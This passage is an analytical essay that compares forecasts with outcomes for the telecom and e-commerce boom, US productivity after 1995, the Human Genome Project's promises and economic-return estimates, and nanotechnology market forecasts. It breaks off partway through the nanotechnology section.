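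A correct forecast of demand did not protect a company from competitors who overestimated it. Global Crossing, which laid cable under the Atlantic, had planned for traffic to double every year, which is roughly what happened. Its managers had also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits, but rivals who expected much faster growth got all three. Global Crossing, which had also expanded heavily on land, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom filed in July, after admitting that its accounts were false.

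The 100-day claim was only one cause of the crash. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom mainly to new technology and new regulation, which made the market's future very hard to forecast. Noam adds easy credit, Wall Street's habit of judging companies by their miles of fiber, and the advantage of large networks over small ones. Each company had a reason to build quickly even if it doubted the industry's figures, but it is hard to see how so many of them could have raised the money without those figures.

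Long-distance minutes, wireless calls and data traffic kept growing at double-digit rates during the crash, at much lower prices. *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025) concludes that demand eventually caught up and that the investment "did not go to waste." That is too favorable an assessment of the fiber itself. Much of what companies laid around 2000 apparently never carried any traffic, because better fiber came on the market. The empty pipes beside it stayed useful for longer, and some carriers later pulled the new fiber through them.

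### Forecasts of online trade

Research firms sold forecasts of how much people and companies would buy online. The largest forecasts were for trade between businesses. Datamation reported GartnerGroup's forecast that worldwide business-to-business sales online would rise from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, a fiftyfold increase. Forrester's *North America Will Lead Global eCommerce To $6.8 Trillion In 2004* covered all online trade, including sales to consumers.

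There is no official result to compare with either worldwide number. The U.S. Census Bureau's figures measure something else. *Census Bureau Surveys Online Business*, from the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo, gives the Bureau's first estimate for 1999, in which American manufacturers alone shipped $485 billion of goods ordered online, more than three times what Gartner counted for the whole world that year.

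The difference comes mostly from electronic data interchange (EDI), in which companies' computers exchange orders and invoices in a standard format. Large companies used EDI over private networks for years before the web existed. The Census Bureau counts EDI orders as e-commerce, while Gartner evidently left most of them out.

A fairer test is a forecast for the United States alone, from Forrester's *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004*. Forrester defined business e-commerce as trade between companies in which the buyer places the final order over the internet. The revised figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2005* show that US manufacturers and wholesalers sold $1.89 trillion online in 2004. That is 70% of the forecast, which would be a respectable result.

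But Forrester's definition excludes orders over private networks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004* reports that EDI made up 85 percent of wholesalers' online sales (excluding manufacturers' own sales branches). If the same share held for all online trade between businesses, only about $290 billion of it took place by other means, and the ratio falls to 0.11.

The true ratio under Forrester's definition lies between these two. The Bureau asked only wholesalers about EDI, so the share for manufacturers is a guess. Some EDI orders traveled over the internet by 2004, and Forrester would have counted those. The survey omits farming, mining, utilities and construction, although Forrester's model also covered only 13 supply chains for physical goods.

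Growth rates suggest that the lower figure is more accurate. Later Census data, which AutoInformed quotes, put manufacturers' e-commerce at $730 billion in 1999, well above the first estimate, and $996 billion in 2004, a rise of 37 percent. Most of the trade that lifts the ratio to 0.70 therefore existed before the boom in forecasts and was not what forecasters were predicting.

Forrester was also wrong about how companies would trade. It expected 53 percent of the $2.7 trillion, or about $1.4 trillion, to pass through "eMarketplaces" such as auctions and exchanges. Agents, brokers and electronic markets together handled about a tenth of American wholesale trade in 2002. At that share, their 2004 sales would have totaled roughly $530 billion, including sales by many agents and brokers that had nothing to do with the internet.

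Electronic data interchange (EDI) does not complicate the retail figures. Forrester forecast $184 billion of American online retail sales for 2004 in *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*, and the Census Bureau's revised figure for that year is $76 billion.

| Forecast by Forrester for the United States | Forecast | Census result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales online, 2004 | $184 billion | $76 billion | 0.41 |
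| Retail sales online, 2005 | $269 billion | $93 billion | 0.35 |
| Business-to-business, 2004, counting EDI | $2.7 trillion | $1.89 trillion | 0.70 |
| Business-to-business, 2004, without EDI | $2.7 trillion | about $0.29 trillion | 0.11 |

The forecast for 2005 comes from Forrester's *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales*, published after a year in which many online shops had failed. Although Forrester knew about these failures, this forecast was further from the actual result than its earlier one.

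Here too, part of the retail gap may come from different definitions. Forrester estimated 1999 sales at $20.2 billion, while the Census Bureau first counted $15 billion. Comparing growth instead of dollars partly removes that difference. Forrester expected sales to grow 9.1-fold in five years, and in the Census figures they grew about 5.1-fold, which is 0.56 of the forecast multiple.

Other firms' forecasts were no more accurate. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that Giga Information Group forecast $233 billion in online consumer sales by 2004. The Census retail figure is a third of that, though Giga may have included services such as travel, which the Bureau counts separately. InternetNews' *N. American Online Retailing to Hit $29.3B This Year* cites a Gartner estimate that 5 to 7 percent of North American retail sales would be online by 2004. The U.S. share was 2.2 percent.

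The famous forecasts were also among the highest. MediaPost's *B2B Better Than Not 2B* (2001) lists predictions of worldwide e-commerce for 2004 that range from $963 billion to $4 trillion. Companies looking for investors could choose among these forecasts and had reason to cite the higher ones. Anyone who now judges the period only by Gartner's $7.29 trillion forecast is also selecting from the high end.

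Some predictions from the time were fairly accurate. The Commerce report cited experts who thought a billion people might be online by 2005, and about a billion were. It also suggested companies might trade more than $300 billion over the internet by 2002. If EDI's share of electronic trade was the same for other companies as for wholesalers, trade outside EDI came to about $250 billion in 2003. But people spent far less online than the research firms had expected.

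American online retail sales passed $184 billion around 2011, seven years later than forecast. By 2018 they were $520 billion, or 9.9 percent of all retail sales, and manufacturers took $4 trillion of orders electronically, 67 percent of their total. But for an investor who required a 10 percent annual return, the seven-year delay cut the present value of a profit by about half.

### Productivity after 1995

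Sales figures cannot show whether the internet made the economy more productive, because online orders often replace orders that customers would have placed by phone or in a shop. Economists had questioned whether computers raised productivity long before the dot-com boom. In 1987 Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for work on economic growth, wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had been growing by about 1.5 percent a year since 1973, half the rate of the decades after the Second World War, even as companies filled their offices with computers. This mismatch became known as Solow's paradox.

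In 1998 the evidence was still mixed. Margherio and colleagues calculated that information technology industries produced more than a quarter of the country's real economic growth, and that information technology accounted for 45 percent of business spending on equipment. But they acknowledged that government data gave only limited direct evidence of higher productivity in the industries that bought the technology.

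Productivity growth had already picked up. From about 1995 to 2004, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by close to 3 percent a year, twice the earlier rate. The economist Robert Gordon doubted that the internet had contributed much. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he argued that the revival was real in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, about 12 percent of the economy. He found almost no revival in the other 88 percent after adjusting for the tendency of productivity to rise in a boom.

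Productivity grew even faster from 2002 to 2004, after companies had sharply cut their spending on computers and software, although Gordon's argument implied that growth would fade when the boom ended. Retailers, wholesalers and financial firms were now producing much more per hour, and for a few years the optimists seemed to be right.

Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh made one of the most careful forecasts in *Projecting Productivity Growth* (2002). They split the growth of output per hour into three parts:

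productivity growth = contribution of more capital per hour + contribution of a more skilled workforce + growth in total factor productivity

They then projected each part for the next decade. Their scenarios differed mainly in how fast the technology for making computers and chips would improve and how much companies would invest in it. The central projection was 2.21 percent a year, with a range from 1.33 to 2.92 percent.

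Output per hour outside farming grew by roughly 2.3 percent a year from 2001 to 2011, so the realized-to-promised ratio is about 1. The comparison isn't exact, because the projection was for a broader measure of output that includes the services of homes and household goods. Growth was well above the projection at first and below it for most of the later years.

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for American lawmakers, was much less accurate about economic growth. In January 2001 it forecast growth of about 3 percent a year over the next decade. Actual growth from 2000 to 2011 was about 1.6 percent a year, just over half the forecast rate. Output per hour grew roughly as economists expected, but after two recessions Americans worked fewer hours in 2011 than in 2000. A growth forecast can therefore be badly wrong even when it relies on an accurate forecast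 of a technology's effect on productivity.

From 2005 to 2019 productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year, half the 3 percent rate of 1995 to 2004. Output per hour in 2019 was about 20 percent lower than it would have been if the earlier rate had continued. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh's central projection was lower than 3 percent and covered only a decade, but even if it is extended to 2019, the ratio of actual to projected growth would be about 0.7.

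John Fernald, an economist then at the San Francisco Fed, showed in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2015) that productivity growth slowed several years before the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis therefore could not have started the slowdown, which was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used a lot of it. Fernald concluded that the years after 1995 had been an exceptional period, after which growth returned to normal. Information technology had raised the level of productivity, and people had mistaken this for a permanently higher growth rate.

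Another possibility is that the gains continued but didn't show up in the statistics, because services such as search engines and online maps are free. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, examined this explanation in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). By 2015 the slowdown had cost the United States at least $2.7 trillion a year in output, far more than existing estimates of the value of free online services. Those services still count toward the internet's social return, but they can't explain the slowdown.

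### Electrification and the J-curve

The long wait before 1995 had a precedent in electric power. The economic historian Paul David described this precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, published in 1990, when computers had yet to show any clear effect on productivity. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

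In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange machines in the order that materials moved through them. Owners had little reason to tear down a working factory, so most of the rebuilding happened only after the old plants wore out. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration, in a statistical sense, to the spread of these motors.

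In 1998, Margherio and colleagues used David's data and wrote that the digital revolution was "happening much more quickly." That was true of the number of people online but less true of what companies did with the technology. Odlyzko thought "Internet time" was a myth and that new internet products and services, apart from the web itself, still needed about a decade to spread widely.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, models this kind of delay. A company that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its work, retrain people and write software. These efforts have lasting value, but national statistics mostly don't count that value as output. Suppose ten employees each produce $100,000 of goods a year, and the company assigns two of them to reorganizing the business. Its measured output falls from $1 million to $800,000 for the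 same hours of work, although the two employees may be producing $200,000 worth of better methods. Once they return to their old jobs, the ten produce $1.1 million a year. Measured productivity first drops by 20 percent and then jumps by 37.5 percent, while the real improvement is 10 percent at most. On a graph, measured productivity over time looks like the letter J.

The model could explain why productivity kept rising after 2001 while spending on computers fell, since companies were by then benefiting from earlier reorganization. It explains much less of the slowdown that followed. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investments linked to computers and software would raise the level of total factor productivity by 11.3 percent at the end of 2004 and by 15.9 percent at the end of 2017. The difference adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over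 those 13 years, while growth in output per hour slowed by about 1.5 points.

Hidden investment is also hard to measure, and the estimates rely partly on stock prices. If the market values a company at far more than its buildings and equipment, the difference may reflect the company's methods and skills. In a bubble, the difference may instead come from overvalued shares, which an economist using 1999 prices could mistake for hidden capital.

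A more basic objection is that a predicted delay can excuse any shortfall. Proponents can treat a rise in productivity as evidence that the technology works, and explain the lack of one by saying that companies are still reorganizing. Electrification does little to answer this objection because, like the railways, it is an example already known to have succeeded. In its early years, a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same as one that will raise it later.

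The argument becomes testable once someone specifies how long the delay should last. David's comparison passed a loose test when productivity picked up five years after he published it. Syverson tried a stricter test in *Will History Repeat Itself?* (2013). He found that productivity growth during electrification came in two bursts, separated by a slow stretch of about eight years, from about 1924 to 1932, and suggested that information technology might also produce a second burst. By 2019 the slowdown after the dot-com era had lasted about fifteen years, and the official figures still showed no second burst.

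## The Human Genome Project and genomic medicine

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. It finished two years early and close to its planned cost. Its leaders predicted when the results would change medicine, but most of those changes came late or in a weaker form. The best-known estimate of the project's economic return is $141 for every federal dollar, but that figure includes the sales of a whole industry and its suppliers.

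### Cost, schedule and the price of sequencing

Francis Collins, who led the American side of the project from 1993, recalled in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999) that the original planners had allowed 15 years and $3 billion. American agencies spent $3.8 billion through 2003, according to the research organization Battelle (2011). That was 1.3 times the planned amount. In 1988 dollars, however, the total was about $2.9 billion, almost exactly as planned.

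Sequencing costs also fell about 14,000-fold from 1999 to 2009, or by half roughly every nine months, according to Collins (2010) in *Has the revolution arrived?*. If they had halved every two years, the usual pace for computer chips, they would have fallen only 32-fold. Collins expected a whole genome to cost less than $1,000 within three to five years. The Day's *Human Genome Project paid off in $966 billion life sciences boom* gave a price of about $1,000 in 2013, and manufacturers have since advertised genomes for $200 or less.

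Researchers benefited quickly. In 1989, after years of work and about $50 million in spending, several laboratories found the gene for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Collins wrote that by 2010 a good graduate student could do the same job in a few days.

### The patient of 2010

In the 1999 lecture, Collins imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. John is 23, smokes a pack a day and has high cholesterol, and his father died at 48. He takes 15 genetic tests, all for diseases he could help prevent. According to the tests, his lifetime risk of coronary artery disease is 70 percent, 2.5 times the average, and his risk of lung cancer is 40 percent, six times the average. His doctor prescribes a drug regimen matched to his genes, which reduces his heart risk to normal. He quits smoking because of the lung cancer result.

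Three of the genes in John's results were hypothetical, because nobody had found them yet. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replied that the scenario was optimistic about the data doctors would have by 2010, and that there was little investment in the necessary studies.

In a 2010 article, Collins reviewed six predictions he had made for that year and judged that all had come true, with some caveats. They were much easier to fulfill than the story of John. One was that predictive tests would be available for a dozen conditions, which could come true even if the tests predicted little. Another was that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal. In the same article, Collins called the project's consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and wrote that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

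John's results would have required a few genes with large effects. Researchers looked for them with genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease. For most common diseases, the researchers found hundreds of variants, each with a tiny effect. A doctor can do almost nothing with a variant that raises someone's lifetime risk from 10 to 11 percent.

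Twenty years later, physician Michael Joyner and epidemiologist Nigel Paneth checked the lecture against the evidence in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019). They noted that nobody had discovered a gene that raises the risk of lung cancer sixfold, while smoking raises it 20- to 100-fold. A review of 18 studies found that telling people about their genetic risks did not change their behavior. For coronary heart disease, genetic scores added little to the risk factors doctors already measured. Trials of genetic tests for setting the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, showed no benefit.

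### The promises of June 2000

President Clinton announced the first draft of the genome on June 26, 2000, with Collins and Craig Venter, the head of Celera Genomics, which had sequenced the genome separately. In the White House transcript, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000), Clinton predicted that doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "in coming years." Venter saw "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes."

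Collins was more specific when a reporter asked about dates later that morning. In the *White House Press Briefing* (2000), he predicted that within ten years people would be able to learn their genetic risks for common illnesses, and that in perhaps 15 or 20 years they would see "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine."

| Prediction | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human sequence for $3 billion | 2005 | Finished in 2003 at roughly that cost |
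| Tests for genetic risk of common diseases | 2010 | On sale by 2010, with limited predictive power |
| Prevention based on a patient's genes in ordinary practice | 2010 | Rare in 2010, with little evidence of benefit by 2019 |
| Complete transformation of drug treatment | 2015 to 2020 | Major advances for some cancers and rare diseases, but not for most patients |
| Cures for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer | "In coming years" | No cure in general use for the first three, and cures for only some cancers |
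| Potential for no cancer deaths | "During our lifetimes" | About 1,700 American deaths a day in 2025 |

The last two predictions have no firm date, so they have no realized-to-promised ratio. The figure of 1,700 deaths a day comes from the American Cancer Society's projection for 2025. In 2000, Venter put the number at about 2,000. The age-adjusted cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, but much of that decline came from less smoking and earlier detection.

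Clinton's examples of progress were drugs for leukemia and breast cancer that were already in clinical trials. In 2010, Collins listed imatinib for leukemia and trastuzumab for breast cancer, probably the same drugs, among the successes. They attack the genetic causes of a tumor, as Clinton described, but they could not have depended on the genome sequence, which was still unfinished.

The expected dates also moved. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) expected genetic prediction to reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so." Ten years after the announcement, in *A genome story*, Collins hoped for a growing list of health benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes." In *Precision Medicine in 2030*, Denny and Collins (2021) set out another vision for the end of the decade. In the 1999 lecture, however, Collins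 had warned that new therapies would generally need many more years of research than tests would.

### Genetic evidence and new drugs

It is easier to measure what genetics has done for drug development. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target, usually a protein, and a disease that a company hoped to treat by acting on it. They counted a pair as having genetic support if studies had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait. They then calculated:

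relative success = chance of success with genetic support ÷ chance of success without it

Drug programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to the market. If 10 of every 100 programs without genetic support succeeded, 26 of every 100 with it would succeed and 74 would still fail.

Only 4.8 percent of the pairs in active clinical trials had genetic support, not counting mutations that arise only in tumors. If these pairs succeed at 2.6 times the ordinary rate and the rest succeed at the ordinary rate, the total number of successes is 0.952 + 0.048 × 2.6 = 1.077 times what it would be with no genetic support. So even a large advantage for these targets currently adds only about 8 percent to the industry's output.

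Other studies find genetic support for far more drugs. The review *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports it for about 60 percent of drugs approved in the decade before 2022. But the genetic evidence often came after the drug. For example, doctors were already prescribing statins when genome-wide association studies linked cholesterol levels to the gene for the protein that statins block. *Integration of genetic evidence to identify approved drug targets* warns of confirmation bias, especially when researchers also count indirect links through related traits.

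Minikel and colleagues likewise found that most of the genetic support in their data appeared after the drug program began. A company choosing a target today may therefore gain less than the ratio of 2.6 suggests. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raises the same doubt about earlier estimates. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence could predict later successes and found that it could for diseases caused by a single gene, which are mostly rare.

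Type 2 diabetes shows how few genetic findings lead to drugs. Two large studies raised the number of genes that GWAS had linked to the disease from 217 to 862. Only two of the 645 new genes were targets of drugs already on the market, compared with four of the 19 genes known to cause related single-gene disorders. Even finding the right gene is difficult, because many variants lie between genes. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* found that two complex methods did no better at picking future drug targets than choosing the gene nearest the variant.

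Some kinds of genetic support appear more useful than others. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) analyzed 100,526 genome-wide association studies in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*. They estimated a relative success of 4.8 for targets where a variant changed the protein itself and the gene affected a moderate range of diseases. Programs that companies had stopped for safety reasons more often targeted genes that affected very many diseases. The 4.8 estimate comes from a subgroup of past programs, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

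Drugs that started from a genetic discovery took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 years to reach approval. At that pace, a discovery made in 2003 would lead to an approved drug in about 2024. The true average is probably longer, since this one excludes programs that are still running. Collins's forecast of 15 to 20 years was thus too short even for a typical successful drug, let alone a transformation of medicine.

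Some important therapies arrived soon after Joyner and Paneth published their critique in March 2019. In it, they described the new cystic fibrosis drugs as having modest effects at huge cost. That October, American regulators approved Trikafta, a three-drug combination that improves patients' breathing far more than the earlier drugs did. Researchers had discovered the cystic fibrosis gene 30 years earlier, before the Human Genome Project began.

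Joyner and Paneth also wrote that GWAS had not filled the drug pipeline. In 2023 regulators approved Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. It acts on a gene whose role GWAS had helped reveal about 15 years earlier, but its list price of $2.2 million per patient supports Joyner and Paneth's concern about cost.

Their broadest finding was that the project had not affected life expectancy or any other measure of public health. That is a demanding test, because a cure for a rare disease can save patients without changing a national average. Still, Clinton had spoken of Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancer, which are common enough that progress against them could change it.

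Joyner and Paneth conclude that the assumptions behind precision medicine, which tailors care to a person's genes, are unsound. The evidence for their conclusion is stronger for predicting disease than for finding drugs. A variant with a tiny effect is almost useless for predicting one patient's future, but it can point to a protein that a drug could affect much more strongly than the variant does. Minikel and colleagues found that relative success did not depend noticeably on the size of the genetic effect.

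### What investors earned

Venter told reporters in 2000 that Celera would make money by helping drug companies interpret the genome. Its parent company had invested more than $1 billion in Celera and in the sequencing machine that both Celera and the public project used. Customers paid for access to Celera's database, but the public project put its own data online every day for free. Celera later moved into drugs and diagnostic tests. Quest Diagnostics bought it in 2011 for about $670 million, when Celera held cash equal to roughly half that price.

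Human Genome Sciences, founded in 1992, planned to develop its own drugs from newly discovered genes. Regulators approved its first drug, the lupus treatment Benlysta, in 2011. GlaxoSmithKline bought the company a year later for about $3.6 billion, paying a small fraction of what its shares had traded for during the genomics boom of 2000.

*Science Business* (2006), by Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School, found that the revenue of publicly traded biotechnology companies had grown enormously over about three decades, while their combined profits had stayed close to zero. Without Amgen, the most successful of them, the companies would have lost money overall. Early shareholders can still earn a return by selling at a gain to later ones, but the later ones may lose money if the profits fail to appear.

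Selling genetic tests directly to consumers has been no safer a business. 23andMe reached a market value of about $6 billion in 2021 but filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, even though sequencing had never been cheaper. As with fiber after the dot-com boom, falling prices helped users much more than they helped many sellers.

### How Battelle reached 141 to 1

Battelle estimated that genome sequencing generated $796 billion of economic output in the United States from 1988 to 2010. It used input-output analysis, which traces spending through the economy using a table of what each industry buys from the others.

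Suppose a government gives a laboratory $100. The laboratory pays $60 in wages and buys $40 of chemicals. The chemical company pays $20 in wages and buys $20 of bottles from a glassmaker, which spends all $20 on wages. Gross output, the total of everyone's sales, is 100 + 40 + 20 = $160. This counts the bottles three times, because their price is also part of the price of the chemicals and the cost of the research. Value added, which subtracts what each organization buys from the others, is 60 + 20 + 20 = $100.

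Battelle's total also includes what employees spend. If the workers in the example spend $50 of their wages in shops, gross output rises to at least $210. More generally, if every dollar of sales leads to another *a* dollars of purchases, the total is

1 + a + a² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

With *a* at two-thirds, each dollar becomes $3 whether or not the laboratory finds the cause of a disease.

Each dollar spent on the Human Genome Project itself became $2.98 in Battelle's model. A study of the whole budget of the National Institutes of Health, released the same day, found a similar effect. It estimated that $31.2 billion of spending in 2010 had generated more than $68 billion, or about 2.2 to 1, according to NHGRI, the genome institute that Collins once led. Battelle arrived at 141 to 1 by adding the output of the entire genomics industry:

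| Billions of 2010 dollars | Direct output | Total output | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, 1988–2003 | 5.6 | 16.8 | 2% |
| Later federal genomics research, 2004–2010 | 7.2 | 21.5 | 3% |
| Genomics industry, 1993–2010 | 252.0 | 757.9 | 95% |
| Total | 264.8 | 796.3 | 100% |

Dividing $796.3 billion by the project's $5.6 billion gives 141. The $3.8 billion that people often quote with this ratio is the same spending before adjusting for inflation.

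Crediting the project with the whole industry enlarges the total, as broad definitions did for the nanotechnology market. Genomics companies already employed about 15,000 people in 1993, long before the sequence existed, and 37,000 in 2010. Battelle tried to include only companies whose later work depended on the sequence, but it counted all of their relevant output.

Battelle had to assume what share of drug companies' research involved genomics. It used a figure that rose to 20 percent by 2010, citing an estimate that personalized medicine made up between 12 and 50 percent of their research pipelines. It counted this research spending as output, although research is a cost until it produces something people want. The spending came to $9.1 billion in 2010, about two-fifths of the genomics industry's direct output that year.

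### Objections and the choice of denominator

Economists objected as soon as the first estimate appeared. Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?* quotes Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University, who accepted that Battelle had applied a conventional method reasonably well. But he argued that Battelle had counted the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome as a benefit, when they were part of the project's cost. He had no doubt that the project was valuable, but thought its dollar value was hard to determine.

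Martin Grueber, who helped write the Battelle study, defended input-output analysis as the best way to get "a big-picture sense" of the research. He acknowledged that the government could have used the money for other things, such as lower taxes, but said the team "weren't getting engaged in that discussion." Without that comparison, the result is not a return on investment in the ordinary sense. For example, Battelle's total includes the salary of a scientist who would otherwise have had a similar job elsewhere, even though employing that scientist added much less than the salary to the economy.

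Greg Lucier, who ran Life Technologies, a sequencing equipment company whose foundation had paid for the study, called the method "pretty conservative." Battelle cautioned that economic impact might not be the best measure of a public research program, and devoted much of its study to uses in medicine, farming and other fields.

Battelle's *Impact of Genomics on the US Economy* (2013) raised the estimate of total output to $965 billion by 2012 and described the result as a "leverage ratio" instead of a return on investment. The ratio was 178 to 1 on the project's own funding of $5.4 billion in 2012 dollars. Including another $9.1 billion that the government had spent on related research lowered it to 65 to 1. The same change would have reduced the first study's figure from 141 to about 62.

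The update also reported value added, which avoids counting the same goods repeatedly. Battelle's totals give these ratios, which differ slightly from its published ones because of rounding and because it subtracted the original dollar in the 65:

| Measure, 1988–2012, in 2012 dollars | Per dollar of project funding ($5.4 billion) | Per dollar of all federal genomics funding ($14.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
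| Total output, $966 billion | 179 | 67 |
| Total value added, $462 billion | 85 | 32 |
| Direct value added, $117 billion | 22 | 8 |

Even the 8 includes wages and leaves private investment out of its denominator, so it is not a profit or a net gain. Cossins reports in *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy* that analysts also objected to ignoring other investors, which they thought gave the government too much credit. The economist Julia Lane called the numbers "ridiculous," and other critics wanted to judge the project by its effect on health.

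United for Medical Research, a coalition that seeks more federal research funding, sponsored the update. Fierce Biotech's *Genomics industry contributed $1 trillion to U.S. economy in last 25 years* described the study as a likely tactic to persuade Congress. The U.S. Department of Energy still repeats the 141 to 1 ratio on its *Economic Benefits* page, where it also notes that a news article in *Nature* had questioned the method.

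A better estimate would compare what happened with what would have happened without the public project. Industry leaders told Battelle that without it their business would be far behind or would not exist. But Celera was also sequencing the genome, so the likely alternative by 2000 was a later or more restricted sequence. The economist Heidi Williams measured part of that difference in 2013, finding that Celera's restrictions on the genes it had sequenced first reduced later research and product development on them by 20 to 30 percent. Keeping the sequence free therefore had a social return, although nobody has converted it into a reliable ratio for the whole project.

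## Nanotechnology and the trillion-dollar market forecast

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at scales below 100 nanometers (a nanometer is a billionth of a meter) to make materials, devices and systems. In September 2000 the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds basic research, held a workshop on what the field would do for society. The workshop's report estimated that the world market would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. In 2014 the foundation announced that companies had met this target two years early. But a market research firm that counted only the nanotechnology itself, not the products containing it, estimated 2015 sales at about $34 billion.

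### How the estimate arose

Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, helped edit the workshop's report. In *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology*, Roco (2003) traced the estimate to an analysis of research that companies in the United States, Japan and Western Europe were already doing. The estimate covered the yearly "impact" of products in which nanotechnology would "play a key role." Roco gave only a one-sentence explanation and did not say how the analysts got from research projects to sales 15 years later. They would have had to guess how many projects would succeed and how quickly customers would switch.

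The wording of the forecast also varied. *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* describes the trillion dollars as "worldwide annual industrial production" in 10 to 15 years. The foundation later called it the global nanotechnology market. A reader could take "market" to mean sales of nanotechnology itself, which are much smaller than sales of all the products that contain it.

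Roco estimated that a trillion dollars of products would require about 2 million nanotechnology workers. If each of them created another 2.5 jobs in related areas, as in information technology, the total would be 7 million jobs. Roco also credited information technology with more than one percentage point of annual American productivity growth in the 1990s, and expected nanotechnology to have a similar or larger effect. He gave no date for this, but the slow productivity growth from 2005 to 2019 makes an effect that large unlikely in those years.

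### Lux Research raises the forecast

In October 2004 Lux Research, a market research firm in New York, forecast that sales of products incorporating "emerging" nanotechnology would reach $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15 percent of the world's manufacturing output. According to Assembly's *Nanotechnology poised to affect manufacturing worldwide*, Lux modeled 42 product segments and expected 10 million manufacturing jobs to involve such products.

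Lux followed nanotechnology along a value chain from raw material to finished product. Nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes go into intermediate products such as coatings and memory chips, which go into cars, computers and drugs. Lux excluded "established" nanotechnology, meaning older products that happen to have nanoscale features, such as some metal alloys and microchips. Sales of emerging nanotechnology were less than $13 billion in 2004, so the forecast required them to grow about 70 percent a year for a decade.

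Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers* reported that the same study forecast only $13 billion of nanomaterial sales in 2014. Lux therefore expected every dollar of nanomaterials to correspond to $200 in sales of products that incorporated them. Matthew Nordan, then Lux's vice president of research, defended the larger figure by arguing that the economic impact would come from how companies used the materials. His point is reasonable, since a cheap coating can make an expensive machine much better, but it doesn't justify attributing the machine's whole price to the coating.

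Other firms forecast even larger markets. By 2007 the consultancy Cientifica expected a market of $2.95 trillion in 2015, though about half of that came from counting semiconductors. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* quotes a passage in which Cientifica also misreported the foundation's forecast of 2 million workers as 200 million.

### The case for public money

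President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates nanotechnology research across federal agencies, in his early 2000 budget request. The workshop took place months later, so its estimate can't have prompted the launch, but it became an argument for continuing and expanding the program. Roco cited it in 2003, while Congress was considering bills to authorize several years of funding.

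Nordan, by then president of Lux, used the $2.6 trillion forecast when Congress was deciding whether to renew the initiative. In *Change Required for the National Nanotechnology Initiative as Commercialization Eclipses Discovery*, Nordan (2008) told a Senate committee that the program was a great success and that Congress clearly should reauthorize it, but with more of its money going to developing applications and manufacturing methods. Lux estimated that about $88 billion of manufactured goods had incorporated emerging nanotechnology in 2007, so sales would have to grow thirtyfold in seven years to meet the forecast.

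State governments made smaller versions of the forecast. *Commercialization and Potential for NanoScience Technology* (O'Neal, 2011) describes a Pennsylvania program that used worldwide forecasts to project at least $7.75 billion of nanotechnology products from the state by 2015. Nanowerk observed that the trillion-dollar figure also helped people sell shares. A promoter could say that a company needed only 0.1 percent of the market to earn $1 billion, although most of that market consisted of cars, drugs and computers that the company didn't make.

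### Two verdicts

The National Science Foundation declared success in February 2014 in *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* (2014). The full announcement, which Lab Manager printed, gives Lux's latest estimates that worldwide revenue from nano-enabled products rose from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. The foundation and the initiative's coordination office partly funded the study, and the foundation offered reporters interviews with Roco about its importance.

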